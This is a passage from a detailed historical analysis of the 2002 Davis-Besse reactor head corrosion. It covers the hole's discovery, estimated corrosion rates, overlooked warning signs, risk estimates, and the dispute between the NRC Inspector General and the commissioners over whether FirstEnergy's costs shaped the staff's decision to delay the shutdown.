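The staff's argument was coherent, but it was weak evidence of what they had thought in November 2001, because they wrote it after the inspection had shown how large the cracks were and while the Inspector General was investigating the decision. A record from the time would have shown which arguments had persuaded them.

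In his fifth finding, on 30 December 2002, the Inspector General said that the case for the order was well documented, but that the staff had not documented the analysis behind their decision to drop it. He also found that they had not fully understood the compensatory measures when they accepted them. He said the decision might still have been sound engineering judgement.

It was the only one of his five findings that the commissioners accepted even in part. Meserve agreed that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier and made sure both sides understood the measures in detail. He told the Executive Director for Operations to prevent similar oversights. But he called the finding misleading, partly because the staff had documented their reasons, "albeit belatedly".

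The finding concerned what the staff had understood and written down when they made the decision, so the belated letter did not contradict it. Meserve also pointed out that the Inspector General had not challenged the staff's technical assessment of FirstEnergy's case, but the staff had left little written analysis to challenge. In 2004 GAO concluded that, without specific guidance and with so few records, it could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

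## The discovery of the hole in the reactor head, February and March 2002

Davis-Besse ran until 16 February 2002 without a nozzle breaking. FirstEnergy then shut it down to refuel and to make the inspection that the NRC had asked for in August. Workers inspecting the head by camera saw a thick brown and red crust over the centre. The crust was several inches deep around 12 of the nozzles and blocked the camera. GAO reported that workers eventually removed about 900 pounds of boric acid. FirstEnergy had blamed leaking flanges for the acid it found in earlier years, but this time no flanges were leaking.

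The crust would have hidden any fresh deposit from a cracked nozzle, so the workers relied on ultrasound. They tested all 69 nozzles from below, found signs of cracks in six, and confirmed cracks in five of the six with a second probe from above. On 27 February FirstEnergy told the NRC that cracks ran right through the walls of three nozzles. The company decided to repair those three and two others.

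On 5 March the workers were machining nozzle 3 from below when the tool suddenly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped over and was leaning on the flange of its neighbour, so some of the steel around it must have been missing. The next day they began removing the nozzle, washed the acid off the head with pressurised hot water, and found a large hole. (GAO dates the discovery to 7 March.) An NRC team arrived on 12 March, and the NRC (2002) published its findings in May.

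The hole, which GAO called pineapple-sized, ran five to seven inches down the slope of the head from nozzle 3 and was four to five inches wide. Acid had removed the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel, and only the stainless steel lining still held back the water. The lining was nominally three-sixteenths of an inch thick, but the team measured between 0.24 and 0.38 inches at the hole. The pressure had pushed the lining about an eighth of an inch into the hole, and GAO reported evidence of cracks in the lining. The workers found a second, much smaller cavity, a quarter of an inch deep, behind nozzle 2.

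The NRC at first described the damaged area as about 30 square inches. In a later analysis, the NRC (2004) put the exposed lining at about 16.5 square inches. The hole was wider at the top than at the bottom, so the larger figure is probably the area of the opening at the outer surface.

### Five cracked nozzles, three of them leaking

GAO wrote that FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles, while the NRC's team listed five. The counts differ because five nozzles had cracks, but only nozzles 1, 2 and 3 had a crack that went all the way through the wall and let coolant out.

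| Nozzle | Axial cracks | Circumferential cracks | Cracks through the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nozzle 46 may have been the fourth nozzle to leak. Its tube had no cracks, but the ultrasound suggested some leakage and slight corrosion behind the tube, and a dye test showed four small marks in the weld. FirstEnergy had not worked out what the marks were when the team finished.

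The only circumferential crack was in nozzle 2, just above the weld, and it went about halfway through the wall. The nozzle was therefore not close to being ejected, the danger that had worried the NRC's staff in November. GAO noted that the number of cracked nozzles and the extent of the cracking matched the staff's predictions. But the staff had not expected a leak from an axial crack to destroy the steel beside it.

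Nozzles 1, 2 and 3 were also among the four at the centre of the head for which FirstEnergy had been unable to show a gap. In October 2001 the company had told the NRC that it would not expect to see acid around these four even if they cracked, because they fitted too tightly. It had calculated an overlap between nozzle and hole of 4 to 25 millionths of an inch. The team pointed out that the manufacturing tolerances were more than ten times larger, and called the company's conclusion unrealistic.

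Davis-Besse's materials and operating temperature made early cracking more likely. Four of the five nozzles came from a single batch of alloy 600 that had also cracked at Oconee 3. The reactor ran at 605 degrees Fahrenheit, about three degrees hotter than its sister plants. The manufacturer had heat-treated the nozzles for all these plants at too low a temperature, which can make the metal more prone to cracking.

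### How a small leak removed six inches of steel

FirstEnergy's investigators thought that nozzle 3 had started to crack in 1990, give or take three years, and that the crack had broken through between 1994 and 1996. Coolant then seeped into the narrow space between the nozzle and the head. The longest crack reached 1.3 inches above the weld on the downhill side of the nozzle, in line with the hole.

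A small coolant leak can leave a lot of boric acid behind. A gallon of coolant contains about 0.03 pounds of the acid, averaged over a fuel cycle. The NRC's team calculated that a leak of 0.001 gallon a minute, far too small for the plant's instruments to detect, would deposit about 15 pounds in a year. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak from nozzle 3 at 0.025 gallon a minute, which by the same calculation would deposit nearly 400 pounds a year. Two years of that would account for most of the 900 pounds, although some acid blew away as dust and some of the crust was left over from 2000.

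Engineers had expected the heat of the head to keep the boric acid dry and harmless. Above 302 degrees, boric acid does begin to lose water and become boric oxide, but above 365 degrees, any remaining acid can melt into a thick liquid that flows downhill and settles into the shape of the metal. This liquid can still contain 8 to 14 percent water and is highly corrosive under some conditions.

Published corrosion rates had wrongly suggested that a leaking nozzle would corrode the reactor head slowly. The NRC's 1988 letter on boric acid gave a rate of no more than 0.019 inches a year at 500 degrees, but up to 4.8 inches a year on cooler steel. In 1993 the owners of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors used a test on a different kind of component to estimate that a leaking nozzle would remove 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year. They concluded that a plant could run with such a leak for at least six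 years and still meet the engineering code. At the estimated rate, a hole the size of the one at Davis-Besse would have taken about a century to form.

The NRC's team found a warning in the report on that test that corrosion would probably speed up as the hole grew deeper and more of its surface got wet. Another test, with a layout and temperature closer to those of a real nozzle, produced corrosion of up to 2.37 inches a year, with the worst damage where the acid entered the gap. The Electric Power Research Institute published the results in November 2001, while the NRC was deciding whether to shut Davis-Besse down.

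FirstEnergy estimated that the hole had lengthened by an average of 2 inches a year, and that corrosion was significant by 1998 or 1999. The NRC's team judged that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years.

### Signs that the plant's staff explained away

If the team was right, the steel was already corroding when workers examined the head in 1998 and 2000. They saw much evidence of corrosion, at those inspections and elsewhere in the plant, but attributed each piece to something else.

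The head itself was the most obvious place to look. No flanges leaked at the 1996 refuelling and only one did in 1998, yet there was more boric acid on the head each time. In 1998 the acid was rust-brown near the centre. FirstEnergy's procedure described rust-coloured acid as the likely sign of corrosion, but the company put the colour down to the acid's age. In 2000 the acid looked like lava, was more than an inch thick over much of the head, and was so hard that workers needed crowbars to break it up.

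Workers cleaned the head again that year, but a videotape made afterwards still showed a thick layer of acid around the central nozzles. FirstEnergy blamed five leaking flanges. According to the NRC's team, only four showed clear evidence of a leak. The fifth was at nozzle 3, where so much acid had built up that nobody could inspect the flange properly. The company assumed that the acid had come down from the flange, and apparently did not consider that it might have come up from the nozzle.

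The assumption that the boric acid came from leaking flanges had some basis. Babcock & Wilcox plants had a long history of such leaks, and one of the five flanges found leaking at Davis-Besse in 2000 was leaking badly. FirstEnergy had found that flange leaking in 1998 but postponed the repair, and the flange leak helped to hide the more serious one below.

Leakage from the whole cooling system had also risen. According to GAO, leakage that operators could not trace to a source was about 0.06 gallon a minute or less until mid-1998, then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a known problem with a relief valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate settled at between 0.15 and 0.25, still within the limit of one gallon. The remaining increase over the old level was weak evidence of a cracked nozzle. It was roughly four to eight times as large as the leak later attributed to nozzle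 3, so if that estimate was right, most of it must have come from somewhere else. The NRC's team did not think that leak rates alone could have revealed the problem.

The air coolers, which remove heat and moisture from the air in the containment, were more informative. When coolant leaks as steam, its acid collects on their fins. GAO counted 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001, although the dates in the team's report add up to 27. Seventeen took place while the relief valve was venting into the containment, which explains them, but the later ones are harder to explain. Workers cleaned the coolers twice in the summer of 1999, after the repair, and noticed that the acid had turned rust-coloured. They cleaned them eight more times from June 2000. Flange leaks in earlier years had never made cleaning necessary. At the 2002 shutdown, workers removed 15 five-gallon buckets of acid from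 the coolers and their ducts.

The strongest evidence came from the filters on the instruments that checked the containment air for radiation. Workers normally changed the filters once a month. In May 1999 a yellowish-brown material began to clog them, and by November they sometimes lasted only a day or two. FirstEnergy sent the material to a laboratory, which found iron oxide and said its fineness suggested "a very small steam leak". The laboratory also thought the iron oxide did not come from ordinary rusting of bare metal. FirstEnergy searched the containment several times without finding the source. It installed large air filters to catch the dust and moved the sampling points, but neither step addressed the source.

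In November 2001, while the NRC was reviewing FirstEnergy's request for more time, a survey found a plume of radioactive contamination coming from the ventilation exhaust that drew air from above the reactor head. The plume was a further clue, but nobody analysed what was in it.

FirstEnergy could have made the head much easier to inspect by cutting access openings in the structure above it, as its engineers proposed in 1990. The company cancelled the work in 1992, approved a second proposal in 1994, did not fund it until 1998, and then postponed it until after the 2002 refuelling to reduce spending. Every other Babcock & Wilcox plant except Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 had installed such openings. In 1996 an engineer warned that the acid left on the head made it difficult to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers replied that nozzle cracking was a significant issue but not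 very probable, and told workers to remove the acid "as best we can".

### Why the warnings did not reach headquarters

The NRC's two resident inspectors knew much of this, including the higher leak rate, the cooler cleanings and the rust in the filters. A FirstEnergy official also said he had shown one of them a report in 2000 with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the head. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He said they would not have alarmed him, because he did not know what rust and boric acid together might mean, and he would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting. The other inspector thought he might have read the report and reached the same conclusion.

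The inspectors' supervisors were poorly placed to correct them. The regional office in Illinois was concentrating on plants with worse records. It had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year before the 1998 refuelling, and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which covered most of the 2000 refuelling. The regional inspector who oversaw the work on the head in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion. His branch chief said that nobody had told him about the clogged filters and coolers, and that he might have sent inspectors if he had known.

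FirstEnergy's reputation as a "good performer" made this worse, because the NRC gave plants with that reputation less attention at regional meetings. In 1999 NRC inspectors wrote about the rust in the filters, but they praised the company's efforts to trace it and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". In 2000 the NRC adopted a new oversight system in which inspectors reported only findings of more than minor significance. Leakage below the legal limit did not qualify, so their reports stopped mentioning these signs. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best available, until FirstEnergy found the hole.

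The rating depended partly on what inspectors reported, and a good rating led them to look less closely. A plant could therefore keep its good rating because nobody had investigated the evidence against it.

The NRC had one clear warning that FirstEnergy's precautions were not working. In 1999 it cited the company because boric acid had corroded several bolts on a valve. Inspectors approved the company's plan to improve its corrosion-control programme but did not check whether the company completed it. The following year the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting such programmes because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

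By November 2001, the specialists at headquarters knew that Davis-Besse probably had leaking nozzles, and the inspectors at the plant knew that fine rust was circulating in the containment. GAO thought that a specialist might have recognised the danger if the inspectors' information had been shared more widely. This is plausible but not certain, because the specialists expected acid on a hot head to be dry, and NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only on signs it considered significant. FirstEnergy's employees, some of whom the government later prosecuted, had also given headquarters a misleadingly favourable account of the head. But the NRC's own inspection reports already recorded rust in the filters, which would have been hard to reconcile with the staff's assumption that a leak would leave the steel intact.

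### How near the lining was to failing

The water in the reactor was pushing on the 16.5 square inches of exposed lining with a calculated force of about 35,000 pounds. If all of that lining had given way, the opening would have had the same area as a round hole about four and a half inches across. A hole that size is usually classed as a large break, and it is slightly bigger than the one a broken nozzle would have left, which the staff had considered in 2001.

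In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the head failed, according to GAO. The NRC cautioned that it did not know how fast the steel would have continued to corrode or how the network of cracks in the lining would have grown. FirstEnergy had originally wanted to run the reactor until 31 March, six weeks after the shutdown date it finally accepted. By the lower estimate, the head would then have been little more than two weeks from failure.

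If the lining had burst, the emergency pumps might still have kept the fuel covered and prevented a meltdown. The NRC estimated the chance that the pumps would have failed to do this, using its accident sequence precursor programme, which has ranked events since 1979 by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. In September 2004 the NRC announced a preliminary estimate of 6 in 1,000 for the year before the shutdown.

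Any event above 1 in 1,000 counted as "significant", the programme's highest category. The NRC listed 18 such events since 1979, and four ranked higher than this one. The accident at Three Mile Island ranked first, and a 1985 loss of cooling water to the steam generators at Davis-Besse itself ranked second. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the head, the results ranged from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 100. Varying the assumptions about the emergency equipment gave a slightly wider range.

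This figure is not directly comparable with the staff's 2001 estimate of 5 in a million, although it is more than a thousand times larger. The 2001 estimate covered 47 days, while the 2004 analysis covered a year and included two defects that FirstEnergy discovered only after the shutdown. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the screen through which the emergency system draws spilled water, and debris in that water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Either defect would have made any large leak more dangerous, including one from a broken nozzle.

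Taken alone, the damaged head still raised the chance of core damage considerably more than either of the other defects. The staff had given this kind of failure zero probability in 2001, so a fair comparison would still show that their estimate was too low, though the 6 in 1,000 figure does not show by how much. The figure also does not measure harm to the public. The containment building was undamaged, and the NRC did not estimate the chance of a radioactive release.

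### What a December shutdown would have changed

If the NRC had forced FirstEnergy to shut the reactor down on 31 December, the company would very probably still have found a hole, but a smaller one. The table estimates how much smaller by applying four of the corrosion rates to the 47 extra days the reactor ran. It also shows how long corrosion at each rate would take to get through the whole head.

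| Corrosion rate | Source of the rate | Steel lost in 47 days | Time to go through 6.63 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inches a year | FirstEnergy's average for the hole | 0.26 inches | 3.3 years |
| 2.37 inches a year | Institute's test of November 2001 | 0.31 inches | 2.8 years |
| 4 inches a year | Upper rate in the 1987 industry study | 0.52 inches | 1.7 years |
| 4.8 inches a year | Highest rate in the NRC's 1988 letter | 0.62 inches | 1.4 years |

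On these figures, the hole grew by at most about half an inch during the extra weeks, and it was more than six inches deep and about as long. Nearly all of the damage was there by December, and most of it by the time the NRC issued its bulletin in August. A shutdown order would not have saved the head. To prevent the hole, someone would have had to clean the head thoroughly and find the leak in 1998 or 2000.

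An order would still have reduced the danger by ending, 47 days sooner, the period in which only the lining held back the water. Those days mattered more than the half-inch suggests, because the last part of the corrosion widened the patch of bare lining, and a wider patch bears more force and bends more easily. If the head had as little as two months left on 16 February, it had about three and a half months left at the end of December, and running the reactor until the agreed date in February used up nearly half of that.

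### Slow corrosion or fast: the insurance dispute

All of this assumes the hole grew steadily over several years, but FirstEnergy later submitted evidence that it had not. The Toledo Blade (2007) reported that the company had claimed $200 million from the nuclear industry's insurer, which disputed the claim. The policy covered only damage from "a sudden and fortuitous event", which was hard to reconcile with the company's own finding that the reactor head had been corroding for years.

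For the arbitration, FirstEnergy hired the engineering consultancy Exponent, which worked with a second firm, Altran. Their 661-page report, produced in December 2006, gave a much shorter timeline. By their calculation, the crack in nozzle 3 took 3.2 years to start leaking and another 2.3 years to reach its final length. For most of that time it did little damage. Then, in October or November 2001, the top of the crack drew level with the bottom of a small cavity that had already formed beside it. Corrosion and erosion suddenly accelerated, and most of the hole formed in the last four or five months.

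This timeline would have excused FirstEnergy for missing the hole in 2000, since there would have been little to find, but it would have made the NRC's decision look much worse. If most of the hole formed between October or November and the middle of February, the 47 days after 31 December were between a third and nearly half of that period. The shutdown order would then have stopped the reactor while much of the steel was still in place.

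The theory requires very fast corrosion. Removing even five inches of steel in five months is a rate of 12 inches a year, three times the upper rate in the industry study, although Exponent also included erosion. The theory also has to account for rust that appeared long before Exponent's period of rapid attack. Workers saw rust-coloured acid on the head in 1998 and 2000, and the filters began to clog with iron oxide in May 1999.

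The NRC itself raised this objection on 14 May 2007 in a formal demand for information to FirstEnergy, published as *In the Matter of First Energy Nuclear Operating Company* (2007). The agency noted that the company had previously dated the leak back more than four years and that its consultants now suggested a period "as short as four months". It told FirstEnergy to explain, under oath, how the new timeline fitted the deposits on the coolers, the filters and the head. Twelve days earlier, the company had written that Exponent's analysis described the timeline more accurately than its own.

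In June, FirstEnergy backed away from its earlier letter. In *Response to Demand for Information*, Hagan (2007), the president of its nuclear subsidiary, wrote that the company stood by its original account of the causes. He said the letter might have given the wrong impression that the company endorsed everything in Exponent's report, which was expert testimony for an insurance claim. He maintained that workers would have detected the leak before the 2000 refuelling if they had followed the company's programme against boric acid corrosion.

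The NRC never needed to settle the matter to regulate other plants. In *Assessment of Exponent Report Project Number BN63097.001*, Cullen and Collins (2007) asked only whether the inspections required since 2004 would catch a crack in time if Exponent was right. They concluded that the inspections would, and expressly declined to judge Exponent's theory. (This Collins was Jay Collins, an NRC materials engineer, not Samuel Collins, who had drafted the shutdown order.)

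The rust is good evidence that corrosion had begun by 1999, and Exponent's client needed the damage to be sudden. But fine dust in a filter shows only that steel was dissolving somewhere, so it can't establish how much was lost. Corrosion may well have accelerated towards the end, since the older test report had warned that it would as a hole grew. The half-inch calculation uses a constant rate, so it could understate how much steel the reactor lost in its last seven weeks, even if Exponent greatly overstated it.

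## Whether the company's costs decided it: the Inspector General against the Commission, 2002 and 2003

The Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the decision after a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which alleged that the NRC had let Davis-Besse run despite signs of significant cracking and that this had nearly caused a loss-of-coolant accident. NIRS made a similar complaint in July 2002, arguing that the NRC had shelved an order based on its own staff's judgement.

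Bell's investigators interviewed Samuel Collins, engineers and managers from his office, and a senior NRC lawyer. They also spoke to the commissioners' technical assistants, a legal adviser to one commissioner, and FirstEnergy's managers, including Robert Saunders, the president of its nuclear subsidiary. On 30 December 2002 Bell sent the results to the chairman, Richard Meserve, as case 02-03S and asked to hear within 90 days what the NRC would do about them. Bell examined only how the staff reached their decision. He left out the causes of the corrosion and the accuracy of what FirstEnergy had told the NRC, because other investigators were working on both.

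In the first of his five findings, Bell wrote that the staff had considered what an unplanned shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. He concluded that their decision to grant the company's request to run past 31 December without an inspection was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He thought the delay fit one of the NRC's goals, to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, but went against the purpose of Bulletin 2001-01, which was to get the most susceptible plants inspected in good time.

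Bell was explaining both the company's request and the staff's decision to agree to it. Hardly anyone doubted that money was behind the request, and the dispute that followed was about why the staff agreed.

### What people told the investigators about money

FirstEnergy's managers openly told the investigators that they had brought up the cost of an early shutdown with senior NRC officials, and Saunders confirmed his warning to Collins. Some of their other objections, such as the winter electricity supply, were not purely financial. But GAO reported that, after the hole was discovered, the NRC found numerous signs that FirstEnergy had emphasised production over safety at the plant. In one case, the schedule for restarting the reactor had determined how much boric acid workers removed from the head.

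The NRC's staff also spoke openly to Bell about cost, but much of what they said concerned the original deadline of 31 December, which they had chosen partly to spare the companies undue expense. Bell also quoted an e-mail in which a senior manager wrote that the NRC could justify closing the plants that day, but that "it would clearly be punitive" to do so if they then had to wait a month for inspection equipment. This is good evidence that the staff considered cost when they let plants run until the end of the year, but weaker evidence about the next 47 days, because the manager was arguing against an immediate shutdown, not for an extension.

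Bell had less evidence about the extension itself. Staff told him they knew FirstEnergy wanted to limit the financial impact of an earlier shutdown. He wrote that "to that end" the NRC pursued the talks that led to a compromise. One senior official said the staff had considered the large cost to FirstEnergy of an ordered shutdown, particularly if the inspection then found no cracks. An engineer thought it made no sense to stop the reactor on 31 December if it would sit idle for six weeks until the equipment arrived.

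These statements show that the staff had the company's costs in mind while they negotiated. But Bell did not quote anyone as saying they accepted the February date because of those costs. The phrase that comes closest to linking the talks to FirstEnergy's costs, "to that end", is Bell's own.

Some officials worried about the effects of a shutdown order. An engineer said that a company would get a "black eye" even if it was prepared to fight the order, and that a legal challenge would damage its relationship with the NRC, bring bad local press and perhaps hurt its financial rating. A manager said that outsiders would see an order as a bad sign for the nuclear industry, and that it would undermine confidence in the industry's ability to make the right decisions.

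Critics found the manager's remark especially damaging. Lochbaum quoted it on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Clean Air, Climate Change and Nuclear Safety* (2004), and told the senators that the NRC should worry more about safety and less about the industry's public relations. The criticism was fair, since an industry's reputation is not a reason to leave a reactor running. But the wish to avoid an order does not explain why the staff accepted a February shutdown, because according to both Saunders and Collins, FirstEnergy had offered to shut down without an order. A voluntary shutdown on 31 December would have avoided most of the harm to the company's reputation, though FirstEnergy would still have lost several weeks of output.

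### What a winter shutdown would have cost

Bell explained why the cost of an early shutdown mattered more to companies than it once had, though he did not estimate that cost. Under the traditional system of regulated prices, an electricity company could pass most of its costs on to customers, including the cost of a shutdown forced by a federal regulator. From the early 1990s the industry moved towards competition, and shareholders bore more of the loss from a shutdown.

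The agreement allowed FirstEnergy to avoid both of its options for meeting a December deadline. The company could have stopped the reactor for the inspection, restarted it on the old fuel and stopped it again to refuel, which would have meant paying for two shutdowns. Or it could have left the reactor idle until the new fuel arrived in February.

*Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants*, a business school case study (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009), reported that FirstEnergy at first expected the 2002 shutdown to last two to three months and cost $15 million to $30 million. At that rate, $7.5 million to $10 million a month, 47 idle days would have cost roughly $12 million to $16 million. The projection was for a different shutdown and included repairs, so it may not be a good guide to the price of replacing the plant's electricity in midwinter. Still, the cost was probably in the millions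 or low tens of millions, enough to explain why FirstEnergy pressed for the delay.

The 2002 shutdown lasted 26 months and cost $588.9 million, according to Allen and colleagues. If the reactor had stopped on 31 December, workers would very probably have found the hole then, and the company would have faced most of the same expense, only earlier. Nobody in the negotiations knew this. They were weighing the cost of a short inspection that might find nothing.

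### When the NRC may take cost into account

Collins told the Inspector General that it was proper for the staff to think about a company's costs. If they had some flexibility and could reduce the burden while maintaining safety, he said, "we should take that business case into consideration". He described weighing the NRC's four performance goals against one another, but added that maintaining safety was always paramount.

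These two descriptions are not quite consistent. If officials weigh safety against cost, a large enough saving can outweigh a small loss of safety. If safety is paramount, they must first rule out any option that isn't safe enough, and can consider cost only when choosing among the rest. American law requires the second approach, at least up to the minimum of adequate protection.

In 1985 the Commission adopted a version of its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, to limit when its staff could impose new requirements on existing plants. The staff first had to show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down because its wording could allow the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate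 protection required. The court held that the NRC must set and enforce adequate protection as a minimum without regard to cost, and may weigh cost only when it considers requiring more. It also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

The Commission rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version the following year. Under it, the staff do not have to justify the cost of a measure that is necessary for adequate protection, or one that brings a plant back into compliance with its licence or the regulations. But if there are several ways of achieving adequate protection and the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing among them.

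Unless the reactor would be adequately safe until 16 February, the staff could therefore not lawfully choose that date over December to save FirstEnergy money, however large the saving. In the draft order, Collins had written that he lacked reasonable assurance of adequate protection without a timely inspection. While he held that view, the law did not allow him to give FirstEnergy more time because of the cost.

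The NRC likewise defines a burden as unnecessary only if it goes beyond what is "necessary and sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance of safety. When Bell wrote in his first finding that the delay was in keeping with the goal of reducing unnecessary burden, he therefore implied that a December inspection was more than adequate protection required. But in his second and fifth findings he relied on the draft order, in which Collins had taken the opposite view, and he never said which view he accepted.

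Outsiders also can't easily tell whether officials have kept cost out of the judgement. The NRC has no numerical definition of adequate protection, and the danger from a growing crack rises gradually, so there was no particular day in the winter of 2001 when Davis-Besse became too dangerous. An official who knew that an early shutdown would cost millions might sincerely conclude that seven more weeks were safe enough, but might have concluded otherwise if the shutdown had cost nothing. The court's rule forbids cost to influence that conclusion, but it might do so without the official noticing.

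### The commissioners' reply

Meserve replied on 8 January 2003 on behalf of all five commissioners, and the NRC released his letter to the press two days later. He accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said Bell had done a "significant disservice" by publishing a report that drew attention away from the real safety issue, the unexpected corrosion of the head.

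Meserve rejected the finding about cost outright. He wrote that the NRC's first duty was to ensure adequate protection, and that it considered other goals, including reducing regulatory burden, only after that. He said the staff had asked for inspections because they were worried about safety, and had let the reactor run only after the relevant experts agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out continued operation. In his view, Bell was therefore wrong to imply that the two goals had conflicted and that the staff had put economics ahead of safety.

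Bell's office did not withdraw any part of the report. George Mulley, a senior investigator who had signed it, told the construction magazine ENR that it was completely accurate but that people were attributing conclusions to it that it did not contain. The investigators had not found that the staff gave too much weight to the financial side or sacrificed public health and safety.

Mulley's answer narrowed the disagreement considerably. Officials can check that an option is safe and still choose it largely because it is cheaper, so Bell could be right about the motive even if Meserve was right that the staff had checked safety. But Bell had written that the delay served the goal of reducing burden and was contrary to the goal of timely inspections, which does suggest, as Meserve objected, that the staff gave up some safety to save the company money. If Bell meant only that cost motivated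 a delay the staff believed to be safe, he could have said so in the finding.

Three of the staff had voted for the order just before the unanimous vote, which weakens Meserve's argument from unanimity. They did not file a formal dissent, but they may have been reluctant to. In a survey the Inspector General published in late 2002, which Lochbaum cited to the Senate, only 53 percent of NRC employees felt it was safe to speak up in the agency. The survey covered the whole NRC a year after the decision, so it doesn't show that any of the three felt pressure, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a formal dissent as full agreement.

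### Hindsight on both sides

The commissioners complained that the Inspector General had judged the staff in hindsight. The staff had not known about the corrosion when they made their decision, and Meserve said that using it to criticise them was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He was also annoyed because he thought the New York Times had misread the report as showing that the staff had accepted the corrosion.

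The objection is right in principle, because officials can use only the information they have or could reasonably have obtained, but it does not apply to most of what Bell wrote. He had excluded the origins of the corrosion from his inquiry, and none of his five findings mentions the corrosion. He based them on documents from the autumn of 2001 and on what the staff later told him about their reasons. Anyone could have made the same criticisms on 1 December 2001, three months before workers found the hole.

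The hindsight argument is stronger against GAO's consultants, who later criticised the staff for leaving corrosion out of the risk estimate. But it only partly succeeds, because the consultants relied on test results that engineers had published by 2001.

Meserve used hindsight himself when he argued that the inspection had shown the staff to be right, because the size and type of the cracks were within the range they had predicted and none posed an immediate hazard. Bell had similarly reported that the cracks and leaks were fewer and smaller than the staff's cautious estimates. But the staff had seen neither the cracks nor the corrosion in November, so anyone who excludes the corrosion as hindsight must also exclude the small size of the cracks.

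The inspection did not find a nozzle close to breaking, which it might have if the staff had badly underestimated how fast the nozzles were cracking. This is some evidence that their technical predictions were sound, although it comes from only one reactor. It is not evidence about why they accepted the February date, because the cracks would have been the same whether they did so to save money or on safety grounds. NIRS had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same inspection, arguing that the cracked nozzles vindicated the staff who had wanted the order.

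### Considering cost, being moved by it and putting it above safety

This dispute mixes three claims. The mildest is that the staff considered FirstEnergy's costs. The staff told the investigators that they had, and Collins defended the practice. Meserve denied that cost had driven the decision, but not that the staff had considered it.

A stronger claim is that the staff would not have agreed to February if the company's costs had not influenced them. There is a good argument for this. A finding that seven more weeks were safe enough can explain why the staff allowed the delay, but not why anyone wanted it. Nobody claimed that waiting would make the nozzles safer. FirstEnergy chose 16 February because that was the earliest it could get its fuel, not because it had calculated how long the nozzles could last. The staff then considered whether the reactor could safely run until a date that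 suited the company.

The other reasons for waiting do not seem strong enough to replace cost as the main one. Combining the inspection with the refuelling would have exposed workers to less radiation, which was a real safety benefit, and the winter electricity supply was a legitimate public concern. Inspection equipment was scarce, but the shortage should have eased as other plants finished, and the main harm from waiting for it would have been the expense of an idle reactor. One senior official also told Bell that litigation was a heavy burden on the NRC and that the agency tried to make sure it would win. Bell considered the fear of litigation unfounded because Saunders had offered to shut down voluntarily.

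FirstEnergy's costs were therefore very likely a large part of the reason for the delay, in the sense that without them there would have been little to negotiate about. Bell had strong evidence that costs influenced the company and reasonable, mostly indirect, evidence that they influenced the staff. He did not show how much the staff cared about these costs compared with avoiding a legal fight or keeping the inspection teams available.

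The most serious claim is that the staff put cost above safety, and Bell's office expressly said it had not found this. No witness told the investigators that they had thought the reactor unsafe but given way to save FirstEnergy money. The staff expected the cracks to grow only slightly in seven weeks. In their status note, the NRC staff acknowledged that the risk figures were above the normal guidelines but denied that there was an "undue risk" to the public, a term from the standard of adequate protection. Those guidelines covered licence changes and maintenance, and a plant can exceed them and still be adequately safe.

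But the commissioners claimed not only that nobody had knowingly sacrificed safety, but also that the staff had settled the safety question before considering cost. The record gives several reasons to doubt the second claim. Cost had been part of the discussion since the staff chose the December deadline. An internal NRC memorandum shows that Collins already knew about FirstEnergy's financial concerns on 21 November, the day Travers sent the draft order to the commissioners. Eight days later he accepted the February date, although nobody had learned anything new about the condition of the nozzles.

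Saunders also gave the investigators an account that fits badly with the commissioners' version. According to the record of his October 2002 interview, which NIRS quoted in a June 2003 letter to the NRC, he said that Collins "may have told him" before he left the agency's headquarters on 28 November that the NRC would accept the company's measures. Bell did not include this in his report. Collins learned how the staff had voted only on 29 November, so if Saunders remembered correctly, Collins had decided before he heard that the experts were unanimous. But Saunders was unsure, and he was speaking almost a year later. Collins had also attended part of the staff's discussion that day and may already have known how most of them were leaning.

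It is also unclear what standard the staff used to settle the safety question. The new chairman, Nils Diaz, wrote to NIRS on 9 June 2003 that the staff had been right to use the five principles in the licence-change guide. But when the staff briefed the commissioners' assistants on 30 November 2001, they acknowledged that four of the five were not explicitly met. The NRC had not written the guide to define adequate protection, so Lochbaum oversimplified when he told the Senate that 20 percent could not be a passing grade for nuclear safety. Yet if the guide did not settle whether the plant was safe enough, the staff must have relied on some other test, which they did not write down.

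Between the summer and the end of November, the staff may have lowered the amount of proof they required from FirstEnergy without seeing this as a concession to cost. If the company's costs contributed to that change, they affected the judgement of what was safe enough, which the 1987 ruling forbids. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the prospect of a legal challenge or a reassuring view of crack growth could have had the same effect.

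GAO searched the NRC's files and found nothing "to support or refute" the agency's denial that cost had driven the decision. The staff had kept no record of the meeting on 28 November, so the files would probably look the same whichever side was right. The commissioners therefore had little written evidence for their claim that safety came first. Bell had to rely largely on what people remembered a year later, when they already knew about the hole.

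## Penalties and prosecutions for misleading the NRC, 2002 to 2010

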